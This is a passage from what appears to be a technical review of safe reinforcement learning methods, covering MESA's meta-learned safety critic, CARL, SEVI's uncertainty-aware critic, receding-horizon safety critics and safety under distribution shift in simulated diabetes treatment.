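The first phase meta-trains the safety critic on the source data. Write $\psi$ for all of the critic's weights and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}(\psi, \mathcal{D})$ for its squared error on transitions from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, with the same recursive training target as in Recovery RL. In each iteration, the algorithm draws $K$ source datasets and takes one trial step on each:

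$$\psi'_j = \psi - \alpha_1 \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_j).$$

It then changes the shared weights to lower the error after those trial steps:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \alpha_2 \sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}(\psi'_j, \mathcal{D}_j).$$

The second phase adapts the critic to the target environment with $M$ ordinary gradient steps:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \alpha_1 \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_{\text{target}}).$$

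The same small dataset trains the recovery policy $\pi_{\text{rec}}$, whose weights are $\omega$, to choose actions with a low estimated risk:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \beta\, \nabla_\omega\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{target}}}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s, \pi_{\text{rec}}(s))\big].$$

Luo and colleagues train the recovery policy only on states from the target environment and do not meta-learn it, so the source data can influence it only through the critic. The policy is therefore vulnerable to the critic's mistakes, especially underestimates of risk. Luo and colleagues note that the adapted critic would also work with methods that reject risky actions and need no recovery policy, such as those of Srinivasan and colleagues and Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

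In the third phase, the agent learns its task by trial and error in the target environment while protected by Recovery RL. Its new experience is added to the target data, and the critic and both policies continue to train.

Luo and colleagues' published pseudocode differs from this description in two places. One is that it also updates the recovery policy on target data during the first phase. Taken literally, this means meta-training could not begin until someone had collected data from the damaged robot. If the recovery policy trains only in the second phase, engineers can meta-train a critic once and adapt it to each new fault.

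The other difference, which matters more for safety, is that the pseudocode stores the task policy's proposed action with the violation label and the executed action with the reward. Thananjeyan and colleagues do the reverse in Recovery RL. A critic trained on MESA's records would learn to rate the task policy's dangerous proposals as safe. The reversal is probably a mistake, because Luo and colleagues say they follow Recovery RL, but anyone who implements MESA from the pseudocode should swap the two actions.

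The table lists the main settings and the tasks that used different values.

| Setting | Usual value | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training iterations | 10,000 | 15,000 for the two running robots |
| Source datasets per iteration, $K$ | 5 | |
| Trial steps per dataset | 1 | |
| Step size for trial steps and adaptation, $\alpha_1$ | 0.001 | |
| Step size for the shared weights, $\alpha_2$ | 0.00001 | |
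| Adaptation steps on target data, $M$ | 500 | 100 for navigation |
| Risk discount, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ | 0.8 | 0.65 for the second navigation task |
| Risk threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ | 0.1 | 0.3 for the first navigation task and the four-legged robot |

With the usual discount and threshold, an accurate critic flags an inevitable violation up to 10 steps ahead. In the three tasks that use a different discount or threshold, the limit is 5 steps.

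MESA adapts its critic to the target data in 500 steps, while a comparison critic trained from scratch on that data alone took 10,000. A short adaptation keeps the critic close to its starting weights, which limits overfitting to a small dataset but leaves less opportunity to correct those weights if they are poor.

### Why the agent starts out too cautious

Luo and colleagues expect the meta-learned critic to overestimate risk at first, and consider this an advantage. The critic has learned how risky an action is under the policies that collected the source data. Some of these policies acted at random, and others were trained only to perform the task, not to avoid violations.

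Unsafe states made up only about 4% to 28% of the source transitions, depending on the task. The paper attributes the critic's pessimism to source datasets that consist largely of violations, but the critic can be pessimistic even when most states are safe, because it also assigns a high risk to the safe states from which a reckless policy goes on to have an accident.

In the corridor example, the first of two steps towards the wall had a risk of 0.64 under a policy that always drove on, but only 0.064 under one that turned back nine times in ten. If the source data come from the first kind of policy and the agent now behaves like the second, a critic with a threshold of 0.1 blocks a step that would be acceptable. This caution is useful early in online learning, because the task policy is still untrained and proposes erratic actions, and the critic has seen little of the target environment.

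The high risk estimate holds the agent back once it could safely do more. The recovery policy keeps replacing the step, so the agent can't get down the corridor, and the task policy learns little about what lies further on. Online training should gradually lower the estimate towards 0.064, because the critic now learns the risk under the agent's own behaviour. If each update closed a tenth of the remaining gap, the estimate would fall below the threshold after 27 updates.

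However, those updates need a recorded example of the step, which the small target dataset may not contain and the agent can't add while the critic blocks the action. The estimate then improves only if the critic generalizes from similar states. Overestimates of risk can therefore last longer than underestimates, which tend to correct themselves because the agent takes the action and has an accident.

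MESA's critic is trained with a squared error that penalizes overestimates and underestimates of risk equally, unlike the loss of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critic. MAML doesn't make the critic cautious either, so how cautious MESA is at first depends on how the source data were collected. If the logs came from careful operators who usually braked in time, the critic could underestimate the risk for an untrained task policy that doesn't brake.

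### What MESA takes for granted

MESA assumes that the constraint is the same in every environment, so the critic can learn which states are unsafe from the source logs and only has to relearn which actions lead to them. The method can tolerate some differences in the constraint because the target data have their own labels. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the environments are mazes whose walls have gaps in different places, so a position that is free in one maze can be inside a wall in another. The meta-learned critic still adapted to new gaps in fewer gradient steps than a critic trained on pooled data. But if a warehouse closes an aisle and the target data contain no visits to it, the critic cannot learn of the change before the agent goes there.

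*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) allows constraints, rewards and dynamics to vary between tasks, for example when robots face different goals and obstacles. However, it assumes that the agent can train in simulators, where violations do no harm, and can draw as many source tasks as it needs. MESA, by contrast, is limited to whatever logs exist.

That paper and *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) both prepare a policy to adapt to new tasks. MESA meta-learns only the critic, so the task policy starts from scratch in the target environment. But the same critic can protect an agent on any task, as long as the data cover the states and actions the task requires.

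MESA also needs source environments that resemble the target. Meta-learning treats each environment as one training example, however many transitions its log contains. The tests with running robots used only three or four source environments, with about 400,000 transitions each. More transitions from the same robots would give a more accurate picture of those faults but little information about how faults differ. If every source log comes from a robot with a dead motor, meta-training gives the critic no direct practice at adapting to a slippery floor.

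The fault must also persist, because someone has to collect data after it occurs and adapt the critic before the agent starts. A drone that loses thrust in mid-air can't wait for this. *MAVEN* (2026) trains a quadrotor policy that infers the loss from its most recent flight data and adjusts at once, without fine-tuning. In simulation, this policy coped with severe losses, while one trained only on an intact quadrotor could not. Another policy, trained on losses of 0% to 50% but without this inference, failed when the loss was extreme. MAVEN adapts the policy but does not estimate the risk of an accident.

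*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) studies how to restrict an agent's actions when gravity, mass, friction and other properties change between episodes without the agent being told. MESA's target dataset could then be out of date by the next episode. MESA's critic keeps learning online, so it may be able to follow slower changes such as joint wear, but it has to gather enough new data each time.

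The hardest requirement to meet on a real machine is that the target data must already contain violations, so a damaged robot has to fall, for example, before MESA can protect it. In the simulations, a random policy collected these data, but engineers would want to avoid running such a policy on expensive hardware. The dataset can be small, at least on a simple task. For one navigation task, it had about 100 transitions, 15 of which were violations.

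The second phase trains the critic on target data alone. If that data contains no violations, the adaptation steps would push all the critic's estimates towards 0 and could erase what it had learned from the source environments. Skipping the second phase would not be a good remedy, because MAML's initial weights are meant to work only after fine-tuning. Engineers might do better in this case with a critic trained on the pooled source data.

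## How well did the meta-learned risk measure work?

In simulation, MESA clearly reduced constraint violations on two legged robots with a disabled joint, but made little or no difference on three simpler tasks. Luo and colleagues report that it cut violations by up to half. They did not test it on a physical robot.

### Five simulated tasks

In the two navigation tasks, which come from Recovery RL, a point has to reach a goal without touching obstacles. It moves according to

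$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \epsilon,$$

where $A$ determines how the current position carries over to the next step, $B$ determines how the action moves the point, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The coefficients of $A$ and $B$ differ between environments, so the same command can move the point a different distance.

The third task, cartpole, is to balance a pole on a cart that slides along a rail. The agent violates the constraint if the pole falls below the cart or the cart leaves the rail. The pole's length is between 0.4 and 0.8 in the source environments and 1 in the target environment.

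The last two tasks use HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot that moves in a vertical plane, and Ant, a four-legged robot. Both earn reward for running fast. In each environment, one joint's motor produces no torque, and the target robot has a fault that none of the source robots have. HalfCheetah violates the constraint when its head hits the floor, and Ant when its torso does.

The table gives the size of each dataset, with the number of violations in brackets.

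| Task | Source datasets | Transitions in each | Transitions in the target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 (680) | about 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 (1,200) | about 200 (36) |
| Cartpole | 20 | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant | 3 | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

A random policy produced all the navigation data. For the other three tasks, Luo and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in each source environment and saved its experience from partway through training. The target data again came from a random policy.

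The table counts time steps in an unsafe state rather than separate accidents, because recording continued after a violation. HalfCheetah's target dataset covers only 40 episodes of 1,000 steps each. During online learning, a violation ends the episode, so the offline and online counts are not directly comparable.

How the data were collected also affects what a critic can learn. Data from a damaged robot moving at random include falls, but probably not falls at speed. The source robots had already partly learned to run, so their data are more likely to include falls at speed. This is a reason to expect the source data to help even when the target dataset contains thousands of violations.

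### The comparison methods

The comparison included five other methods. One was SAC, which ignores safety. Another, Recovery RL with a critic trained from scratch on the target data alone, tested whether the source data help.

The third, joint training, tests whether meta-learning is better than ordinary pretraining. It trains one critic on all the source data and then adapts it to the target data with the same number of gradient steps as MESA. All three methods with a safety critic used the same risk discount, risk threshold and network size, and restricted the agent as in Recovery RL.

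Joint training is the most informative comparison, but meta-learning was not the only difference between it and MESA. According to the published settings, MESA adapted to the target data with a step size of 0.001, and joint training used 0.0003. Both took 500 steps on most tasks, so MESA's weights could move further. The larger step size may also partly explain why MESA's critic adapted faster to new gaps in the maze, if that illustration used the same settings.

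MESA also drew more transitions in pretraining than joint training did. In each iteration, MESA drew two batches of 256 transitions for each of five dataset samples, or 2,560 in total, while joint training drew 256. Over the 15,000 iterations for HalfCheetah, MESA drew the equivalent of 24 passes through the source data, and joint training 2.4. However, MESA updated its shared weights with a much smaller step size, so it's unclear which method these differences favoured. Luo and colleagues report no test with matched settings, so they can't attribute the whole gain over joint training to meta-learning.

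### CARL: planning around predicted accidents

The remaining two methods were versions of CARL, from *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020). A CARL agent first trains in several source environments where accidents do no harm, such as simulators, then adapts to a target environment where they do. Unlike MESA, it needs no data from the target environment before it starts acting there.

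CARL trains an ensemble of networks, five in most of the tests. Each predicts the next state and the probability that that state will be catastrophic. During practice, the agent isn't told which environment it is in, so the ensemble has to represent a range of possible dynamics. For example, if a car's width is unknown, the agent can't reliably predict whether the car will get round a tight corner without touching the edge of the road.

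In the target environment, the agent samples many action sequences and uses the networks to predict where each one leads. It gives a sequence $A$ the score

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\text{number of networks that predict a catastrophe at step } i}{\text{number of networks}},$$

where $R(A)$ is the predicted reward, $H$ is the planning horizon and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. A network counts as predicting a catastrophe if its estimated probability exceeds a caution threshold $\beta$, normally 0.5. If two of five networks do so at one step and none do at the other steps, the sum is 0.4.

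Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ so high that a warning from one network at one step lowers a sequence's score by 10,000. In their HalfCheetah test, the robot's total reward was about 1,400 in its best episodes. In practice, the planner therefore chooses the sequence with the fewest warnings, and reward mostly matters when sequences have the same number. The agent executes the first action, plans again, and continues to train the networks on both old and new experience.

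The CARL test that MESA later adapted used a HalfCheetah with its front foot disabled. After ten episodes in the target environment, CARL had a reward of about 1,400 and the fewest catastrophes of any method. The same kind of planner without the penalty reached nearly 1,200. Caution thus improved task performance as well as safety, plausibly because a catastrophe ended the episode. A version of CARL that avoided low predicted rewards instead of predicted catastrophes reached only 750.

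These scores overstate typical performance because they record the best episode so far in each run, averaged over ten runs. A robot that ran well once and then fell repeatedly would keep its high score.

Zhang and colleagues also used MAML to train the agent's whole policy. That agent did poorly on HalfCheetah, even with 1,500 times as many practice episodes as CARL. The result is weak evidence about MESA, which meta-learns only the safety critic.

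### Results by task

In the navigation tasks, the SAC agent hit obstacles so often that it failed to learn. MESA had slightly fewer violations than joint training. Both versions of CARL did better than MESA in the first navigation task and made little progress in the second.

On cartpole, MESA did about as well as the other methods, but this was a fairly mild test of adaptation. Luo and colleagues used only a pole of length 1.0, so their result doesn't show whether meta-learning would help with a pole much longer than those in the source data. Zhang and colleagues had tested lengths of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 after practice with the same range of shorter poles, and nearly every method failed in every episode from 1.5 upwards.

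MESA's advantage was largest on HalfCheetah and Ant, where it had fewer violations than SAC, Recovery RL and joint training. Its task performance was similar to that of the best alternative, so the reduction in violations did not come from a robot that had stopped running.

CARL mostly satisfied the constraints on these robots, but Luo and colleagues attribute this to its lack of progress at the task, since a robot that hardly moves is unlikely to hit its head on the floor.

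Luo and colleagues suspect that CARL's planner caused its poor performance. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where CARL used the same kind of planner and had the best result on a similar HalfCheetah task. Training length may explain part of the discrepancy, since a reward of 1,400 can look good after ten episodes but poor compared with agents trained for much longer.

Too much caution is another possible cause. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the caution threshold $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 in a simulated driving task, the car often did not turn the corner. It then sometimes hit other road edges that it had not encountered in training. On HalfCheetah, however, the same change raised the agent's reward at the start, so it did not stop that robot from moving.

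The comparison may also have disadvantaged CARL. Its online version could gather experience in the source environments, while its offline version had only the recorded source data. Luo and colleagues don't mention giving either version the target dataset, which MESA's critic trained on before the agent took its first step. Their results are therefore weak evidence that MESA is better in general.

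### Why joint training fell behind

Luo and colleagues suggest that the benefit of meta-learning depends on how much a change in dynamics alters which behaviour is safe. In the navigation tasks, especially the second, safe behaviour changes little. The obstacles stay in place, and steering away from them works whether the point moves slightly more or slightly less than expected, so a single critic can fit all the environments reasonably well.

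A disabled joint changes much more, so a critic trained on all the source data blurs the differences between the robots. Luo and colleagues think such a critic cannot easily adapt to a robot with a new fault.

This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly. They could have trained a separate critic for each source robot and measured how often the critics disagreed about the same action. More disagreement on the legged robots than in navigation would support the explanation.

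The number of source environments could also explain the pattern. The navigation and cartpole tasks had at least 20, while HalfCheetah had four and Ant three. Joint training might do better on the legged robots with data from more kinds of fault, even if each dataset were smaller.

The recovery policy may also have contributed. MESA trains it only on states from the target environment, but Luo and colleagues, in their explanation, refer to a critic and a recovery policy trained jointly on all the source environments. If that describes the comparison method, some of its extra violations could have come from a recovery policy that had learned to recover a different robot, and an accurate critic would not have prevented those.

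### Less target data and partial faults

Two further experiments used HalfCheetah. In the first, Luo and colleagues reduced the target dataset from 40,000 transitions to 20,000, 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500. MESA still did well with 10,000, but it did worse with 5,000 and worse still with 2,500. They conclude that with so little data the critic can't learn the constraint accurately enough.

The smallest dataset that worked had ten episodes, a fortieth of the size of one source dataset. If the share of violations stayed the same, it contained about 600 unsafe time steps. Using a dataset this small would considerably reduce the amount of data to collect on real hardware.

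The experiment reduced the data only for MESA. It doesn't show how joint training or Recovery RL would have done with 10,000 transitions, so it can't confirm that meta-learning becomes more valuable as target data become scarcer, which is the main reason to use it.

In the second experiment, the source data still came from robots with one dead joint, but certain joints of the target robot had between 50% and 95% of their normal maximum power. MESA had fewer violations than joint training and performed the task better. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that MESA can adapt to dynamics unlike those in its source data.

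The source data doesn't include partial power loss, but it may not be a harder test. A joint with 80% of its power behaves more like a healthy joint than a dead one. A joint that is dead in one source dataset works normally in the others, so its new power levels lie between two that the critic was trained on. The test is still relevant because many real motors weaken before they fail.

### Violations before online learning starts

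Like Recovery RL's ratio, Luo and colleagues' curves leave out violations in the offline data, because they start counting when online learning begins. This favours MESA over the SAC agent, but not over joint training or Recovery RL, which used the same target data.

How much the unsafe offline data matters depends on whether accidents are counted by episode or by time step. HalfCheetah's target dataset contains 2,400 unsafe time steps, but they occurred in at most 40 episodes. Suppose SAC had 500 falls during online learning and MESA had 250. Counting each of the 40 episodes as one more fall would raise MESA's total to 290, still far below SAC's. Adding all 2,400 unsafe steps instead would make MESA look much worse than SAC, but that would be unfair because SAC's episodes ended as soon as it fell.

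Neither count measures the damage to a physical robot. In the simulation, the agent kept sending random motor commands after its head hit the floor. An engineer would stop a real robot at that point, which would protect it but produce fewer unsafe examples per episode. The ten or forty episodes of data collection could be the most dangerous part of the procedure.

### How strong is the evidence?

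MESA appeared at a workshop of the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference, not in the main program. The full paper reports its results mainly as learning curves and does not list final violation counts. It also doesn't specify the task or the comparison method for which MESA halved the number of violations. The abstract on the conference website mentions three tasks and the one in the full paper mentions five, but both claim the same maximum reduction.

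Each curve is an average over five runs, with a shaded band of one standard error on either side. With so few runs, a gap between two bands is weak evidence. If the bands of two equally variable methods barely separate, and the results are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Confirming the small advantage over joint training in navigation therefore requires more runs. The larger differences on HalfCheetah and Ant are less likely to be due to chance, but apart from the test with partial power loss, they come from only one target fault per robot.

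Two of the paper's authors included the work in their doctoral dissertations the following year, without new experiments. Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, and Balakrishna (2022), in *Scalable Supervision for Safe and Efficient Online Robot Learning*, present the same results and ablations. Balakrishna leaves tests on a physical robot to future work.

A non-exhaustive search of later literature found no independent replication of MESA and no direct comparison with it by another group. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, studies agents that adapt by using their recent experience as input, without changing their weights. Its safe meta-learning baselines are MAML with a penalty for unsafe behaviour and a newer method called SafeMeta. Both adapt the policy, so the study provides no evidence about whether a meta-learned risk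 measure would do better or worse.

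## Why do learned risk measures fail in unfamiliar situations?

A safety critic learns from a limited set of states and actions, but an agent learning a task keeps moving beyond them. MESA's target dataset helps with a change that somebody has already recorded, such as a dead motor, but it can't prepare the critic for a harder push, a loose cable in a new place or a floor the robot has never walked on.

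### Missed, late and false alarms

Suppose the critic for the robot in the corridor learned about risk on a dry floor, and the robot now drives on a wet one. The critic may give a low risk to a speed at which the robot will skid into the wall. It may warn too late, when the robot is one step from the wall but needs three steps to stop. Or it may warn so often that the robot makes no progress on its task, for example because reflections on the floor make every camera image look dangerous.

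With a lower risk threshold, an agent detects more dangers and detects them earlier, but it also raises more false alarms. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* shows how large this trade-off can be. Its agent switches from its goal-seeking policy to its safety policy based mainly on how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a stable position. On a cart-and-pole task with a limit of 30 steps, the agent made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. With a limit of 70 steps, it reached more goals but made far more mistakes.

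The best compromise was to give the safety policy control above 70 steps and take it back only below 30. With this rule, the cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent without protection, partly because the safety policy kept it away from goals near the ends of the rail. On a simulated drone, however, using two limits made the switching less stable, and a single limit was safer.

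With this better rule, the number of mistakes ranged from none to more than 25 across four pretrained safety policies that differed only in their random seed. In a typical failure, the warning came too late, and the critics' disagreement rose and fell in step with the switching. According to the paper, this happens because the goal-seeking policy takes the cart to states that the safety policy rarely visited during pretraining. The paper suggests using the disagreement as a reason to switch, and continuing to train the safety policy while the agent explores.

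An early warning also achieves little if the recovery policy can't act on it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested recovery policies by starting them in dangerous states that a trained agent had reached. Recovery succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on HalfCheetah and on Go1, a four-legged robot, but only 70% to 91% of the time on Ant. These rates come from one run per robot.

On the Ant task, agents trained with an adaptation of Recovery RL or one of two other methods fell between 38,000 and 55,000 times and learned almost nothing. *SafeExplorer* argues that the methods that rely on recovery failed because the agent depends on the recovery policy to get it out of danger, so it keeps entering dangerous states and never learns to avoid them. Agents trained with the paper's own method reached the target reward in all ten runs and fell roughly a tenth as many times as those trained with the other methods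 that used recovery.

### Randomness and missing data

The same risk estimate can be based on very different amounts of data. Suppose the robot has taken one wet corner 100 times at the same speed and crashed 20 times, and has taken another corner five times and crashed once. The observed crash rate is 0.2 for both, but the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is 0.04 for the first corner and 0.18 for the second. The true risk at the second corner could easily be 0.4, or close to zero. The network may also output 0.2 for a third corner that the robot has never taken, because it looks a little like the others.

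Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of outcomes. At the first corner, the same speed only sometimes ends in a crash, and more data will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so more attempts at the second corner would reduce it.

A risk measure is a probability, so it takes randomness into account, but it doesn't show how much data supports the estimate. Learning the whole distribution of outcomes, as the system for sepsis patients did, doesn't solve this. That distribution describes how outcomes vary, and the network can be just as wrong about it where it has no data.

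What the agent should do depends on how much data supports the risk estimate. An engineer can decide whether to accept an estimated risk of 0.2 if it is based on plenty of data, but comparing it with a risk threshold is close to meaningless if it is based on almost none.

### How SEVI estimates both

Shithil and Liu designed SEVI to tell these cases apart. Its safety critic uses evidential learning, in which a network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible estimates instead of a single estimate.

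The training target is the usual one, the violation label plus the discounted risk at the next step. SEVI converts this target $y$ to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, which can take any value and so suits a normal distribution. It then treats $z$ as a draw from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are unknown. For each state and action, the critic outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe what the mean and variance might be:

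$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}\big(m,\; \sigma^2/\nu\big), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta),$$

where $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown variance. Converting $m$ back from log-odds gives the estimated risk, $Q_{\text{risk}} = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The other numbers give both kinds of uncertainty:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{randomness}}, \qquad \underbrace{\text{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{missing data}}.$$

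The second expression is the first divided by $\nu$, so $\nu$ works like the number of observations behind the estimate. If the randomness is 2, the epistemic uncertainty is 2 at $\nu = 1$ and 0.1 at $\nu = 20$. Computing both takes a single pass through the network.

Training raises the probability of the recorded targets and adds a penalty of $|z - m|\,(2\nu + \alpha)$. The penalty is large when the critic assigns strong evidence to an estimate that is far from the target.

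The agent hands control to the recovery policy if either value is too high:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \ge \varepsilon_{\text{risk}} \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Var}[\mu] \ge \tau_{\text{epi}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{epi}}$ is an uncertainty threshold. SEVI doesn't use the estimate of randomness. It trains two critics and takes the higher risk and the higher uncertainty. The recovery policy comes from 150 to 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot out of near-failures. It stays fixed during online learning, because exploring new ways to recover would be dangerous so close to a failure.

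This design has two weak points. First, the training data contain no examples from unfamiliar situations, so whether $\nu$ is low there depends on how the network generalises. Second, the training target includes the risk of the next state but not its uncertainty, so a familiar action that leads to an unfamiliar state can look well supported until the robot reaches that state.

### SEVI's robot tests

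Shithil and Liu used three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, an arm had to either pull the middle block out of a stack of three without bringing down the top one or fit a square nut onto a peg. In the third, a physical Franka arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of a motherboard.

The researchers first tested whether the critic could tell safe episodes from unsafe ones. For the out-of-distribution tests, they moved the cameras and the stack, misaligned the nut and peg, and added unfamiliar objects and cables around the USB socket. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe episodes detected and the share of safe episodes classified as safe, so guessing scores 0.5.

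| Out-of-distribution test | SQRL-style critic | Ensemble | SEVI, risk only | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block plucking | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Nut on peg | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| USB insertion | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Without the uncertainty threshold, SEVI does about as well as the SQRL-style critic, which outputs a single risk estimate. SEVI's gain in unfamiliar conditions therefore comes from acting on the uncertainty, not from evidential training making the risk estimate itself more accurate.

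Under changed conditions, SEVI still failed to detect 43% of the unsafe USB episodes and 52% of the unsafe nut episodes. It raised false alarms less often, in 9% of the safe USB episodes and 17% of the safe nut episodes.

On the changed USB task, SEVI passed 91% of safe episodes, while its risk-only version passed only 64%. This is odd because SEVI should pass no more safe episodes than the risk-only version if both use the same critic and risk threshold, since adding a second reason to intervene can only add alarms. The two versions probably used different risk thresholds or separately trained critics, which makes it harder to say how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

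A separate test supports the uncertainty estimate more directly. The robot tended to get stuck between two ports on the motherboard, so Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 recorded failures from that spot. On 50 further failures there, the estimated uncertainty fell as the training data grew, as expected if the estimate reflects a lack of data.

The usual alternative is an ensemble of several networks, trained separately from different starting weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where they lack training data. The ensemble of five critics was the strongest competitor in every test in the table. On the physical robot it took 8.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.6 for SEVI, but the robot chose an action only every 100 milliseconds, so both methods were fast enough. Speed would matter more for a larger network or a robot that chooses actions more often.

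In the main test, the agents learned the tasks online on the physical robot, with three three-hour sessions for each method. An agent without a recovery policy averaged 56 unsafe events per session, and its finished policy succeeded in 71% of attempts. The SQRL-style critic with SEVI's recovery policy averaged 35 unsafe events and had a success rate of 68%. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events and succeeded in 83% of attempts. Its risk-only version was again close to the SQRL-style critic, with 32 unsafe events and a success rate of 66%.

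These three protected agents used the same recovery policy, so the differences should come from when they used it. The reduction compared with the SQRL-style critic was 57% on the USB task, 30% on block plucking and only 13% on the nut task. The critic was also least accurate on the nut task. The online test included no ensemble, so it doesn't show whether SEVI prevents more accidents than five ordinary critics whose disagreement triggers recovery.

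SEVI also needs examples of failure before it can run. Besides the critic's training data, the engineers used 50 failed and 50 successful episodes per task to set its two thresholds. Changing both thresholds by 20% altered the success rate by less than 9 percentage points, so their exact values do not seem critical.

### Looking a fixed distance ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* addresses late warnings with a critic that predicts whether a walking robot will get through the next $H$ steps without falling. The label for each recorded state is 1 if no fall followed within $H$ steps and 0 otherwise. These labels come from what happened in the episode, so the critic doesn't have to learn from its own estimates for later states.

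An unsafe example $n$ steps before a fall has only $0.95^n$ times the weight of one at the fall, because a distant fall may have little to do with the current state. Like Lipton and colleagues' fear model, the critic trains partly on a separate store of dangerous examples, which here supplies 80% of each batch. This probably makes the critic overestimate danger.

Five networks make the prediction, and the critic uses the average of the two most pessimistic ones. If an action would lower the predicted safety too far, a filter changes it to

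$$a = a_0 + \frac{\max\{0,\; c - g\cdot a_0\}}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; g.$$

Here $a_0$ is the proposed action, $g$ is the slope of the predicted safety as the action changes, and $c$ sets how much safety the filter requires. The term $\sigma$ is the networks' disagreement, and $\lambda$ is a constant.

When the networks in this design disagree, the pessimistic average falls, so the filter intervenes earlier, but the denominator grows, so the correction is smaller. SEVI instead discards the proposed action completely when uncertainty is high. Each choice suits the fallback available, since SEVI's fallback imitates a human, while the filter can only follow the critic's slope, which is also unreliable when the networks disagree.

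With the published value of $\lambda = 1{,}000$, though, the weakening is slight. Five predictions between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.49, so $\sigma^2/\lambda$ is at most 0.00024. This term matters only when the slope is nearly zero, because it then prevents an enormous correction.

The tests used a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot whose critic had trained on flat ground. They added uneven ground, random action errors and sudden pushes twice as strong as usual. As the action errors became more frequent, an ordinary PPO agent soon failed almost every time, even though it had trained with varied dynamics. A learned barrier function helped considerably, and the receding-horizon critic had the highest success rate overall. Pushes lowered success more gradually, but the methods ranked in the same order, and the differences between them were largest on uneven ground.

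A horizon of $H = 25$ steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With $H = 1$, the filter reacted too late to strong disturbances, and with $H = 50$ it became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it isn't clear which value the main comparison used.

An appendix compares the critic with a predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier method for detecting falls, and reports figures for all three kinds of failure when the robot is pushed.

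| | Receding horizon, flat | SafeFall, flat | Receding horizon, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |

The receding-horizon critic misses fewer dangers and warns earlier than SafeFall, but raises more than four times as many false alarms. SafeFall warns late partly because its labels mark only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. On unfamiliar ground, the critic misses twice as many dangers as on flat ground, and its warnings come about a tenth of a second later.

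The error rates may be unreliable because they don't match the accuracy in the same appendix. If the critic made fewer than 10% errors of each kind on flat ground, its accuracy should be well above 80%, but the appendix reports 62%.

A wrong model of the dynamics can also cause false alarms. One version of the critic judged only states and relied on the simulator's standard model to predict the next state. In one example on uneven ground, it predicted that the safety value would drop to about 0.5, but the state the robot actually reached had a value close to 1. The filter then corrected the action unnecessarily. The version that takes the action as an input coped better with pushes and uneven ground, though not with very frequent action errors.

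### When the patient changes

Patients, like robots, can differ in their dynamics without any visible sign. For example, the same dose of insulin lowers blood glucose by different amounts in different people. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested whether agents that learn to treat one simulated patient safely remain safe with others.

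The agents recommended insulin doses and meals for type 1 diabetes and for type 2 diabetes with and without an insulin pump. For each condition and age group, an agent trained on a single patient and then treated nine others without further training. Test episodes lasted seven simulated days, compared with one day in training.

The main score was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The table shows this score for eight algorithms that enforce a cost limit during training, then how many percentage points a predictive shield added to it on the new patients.

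| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
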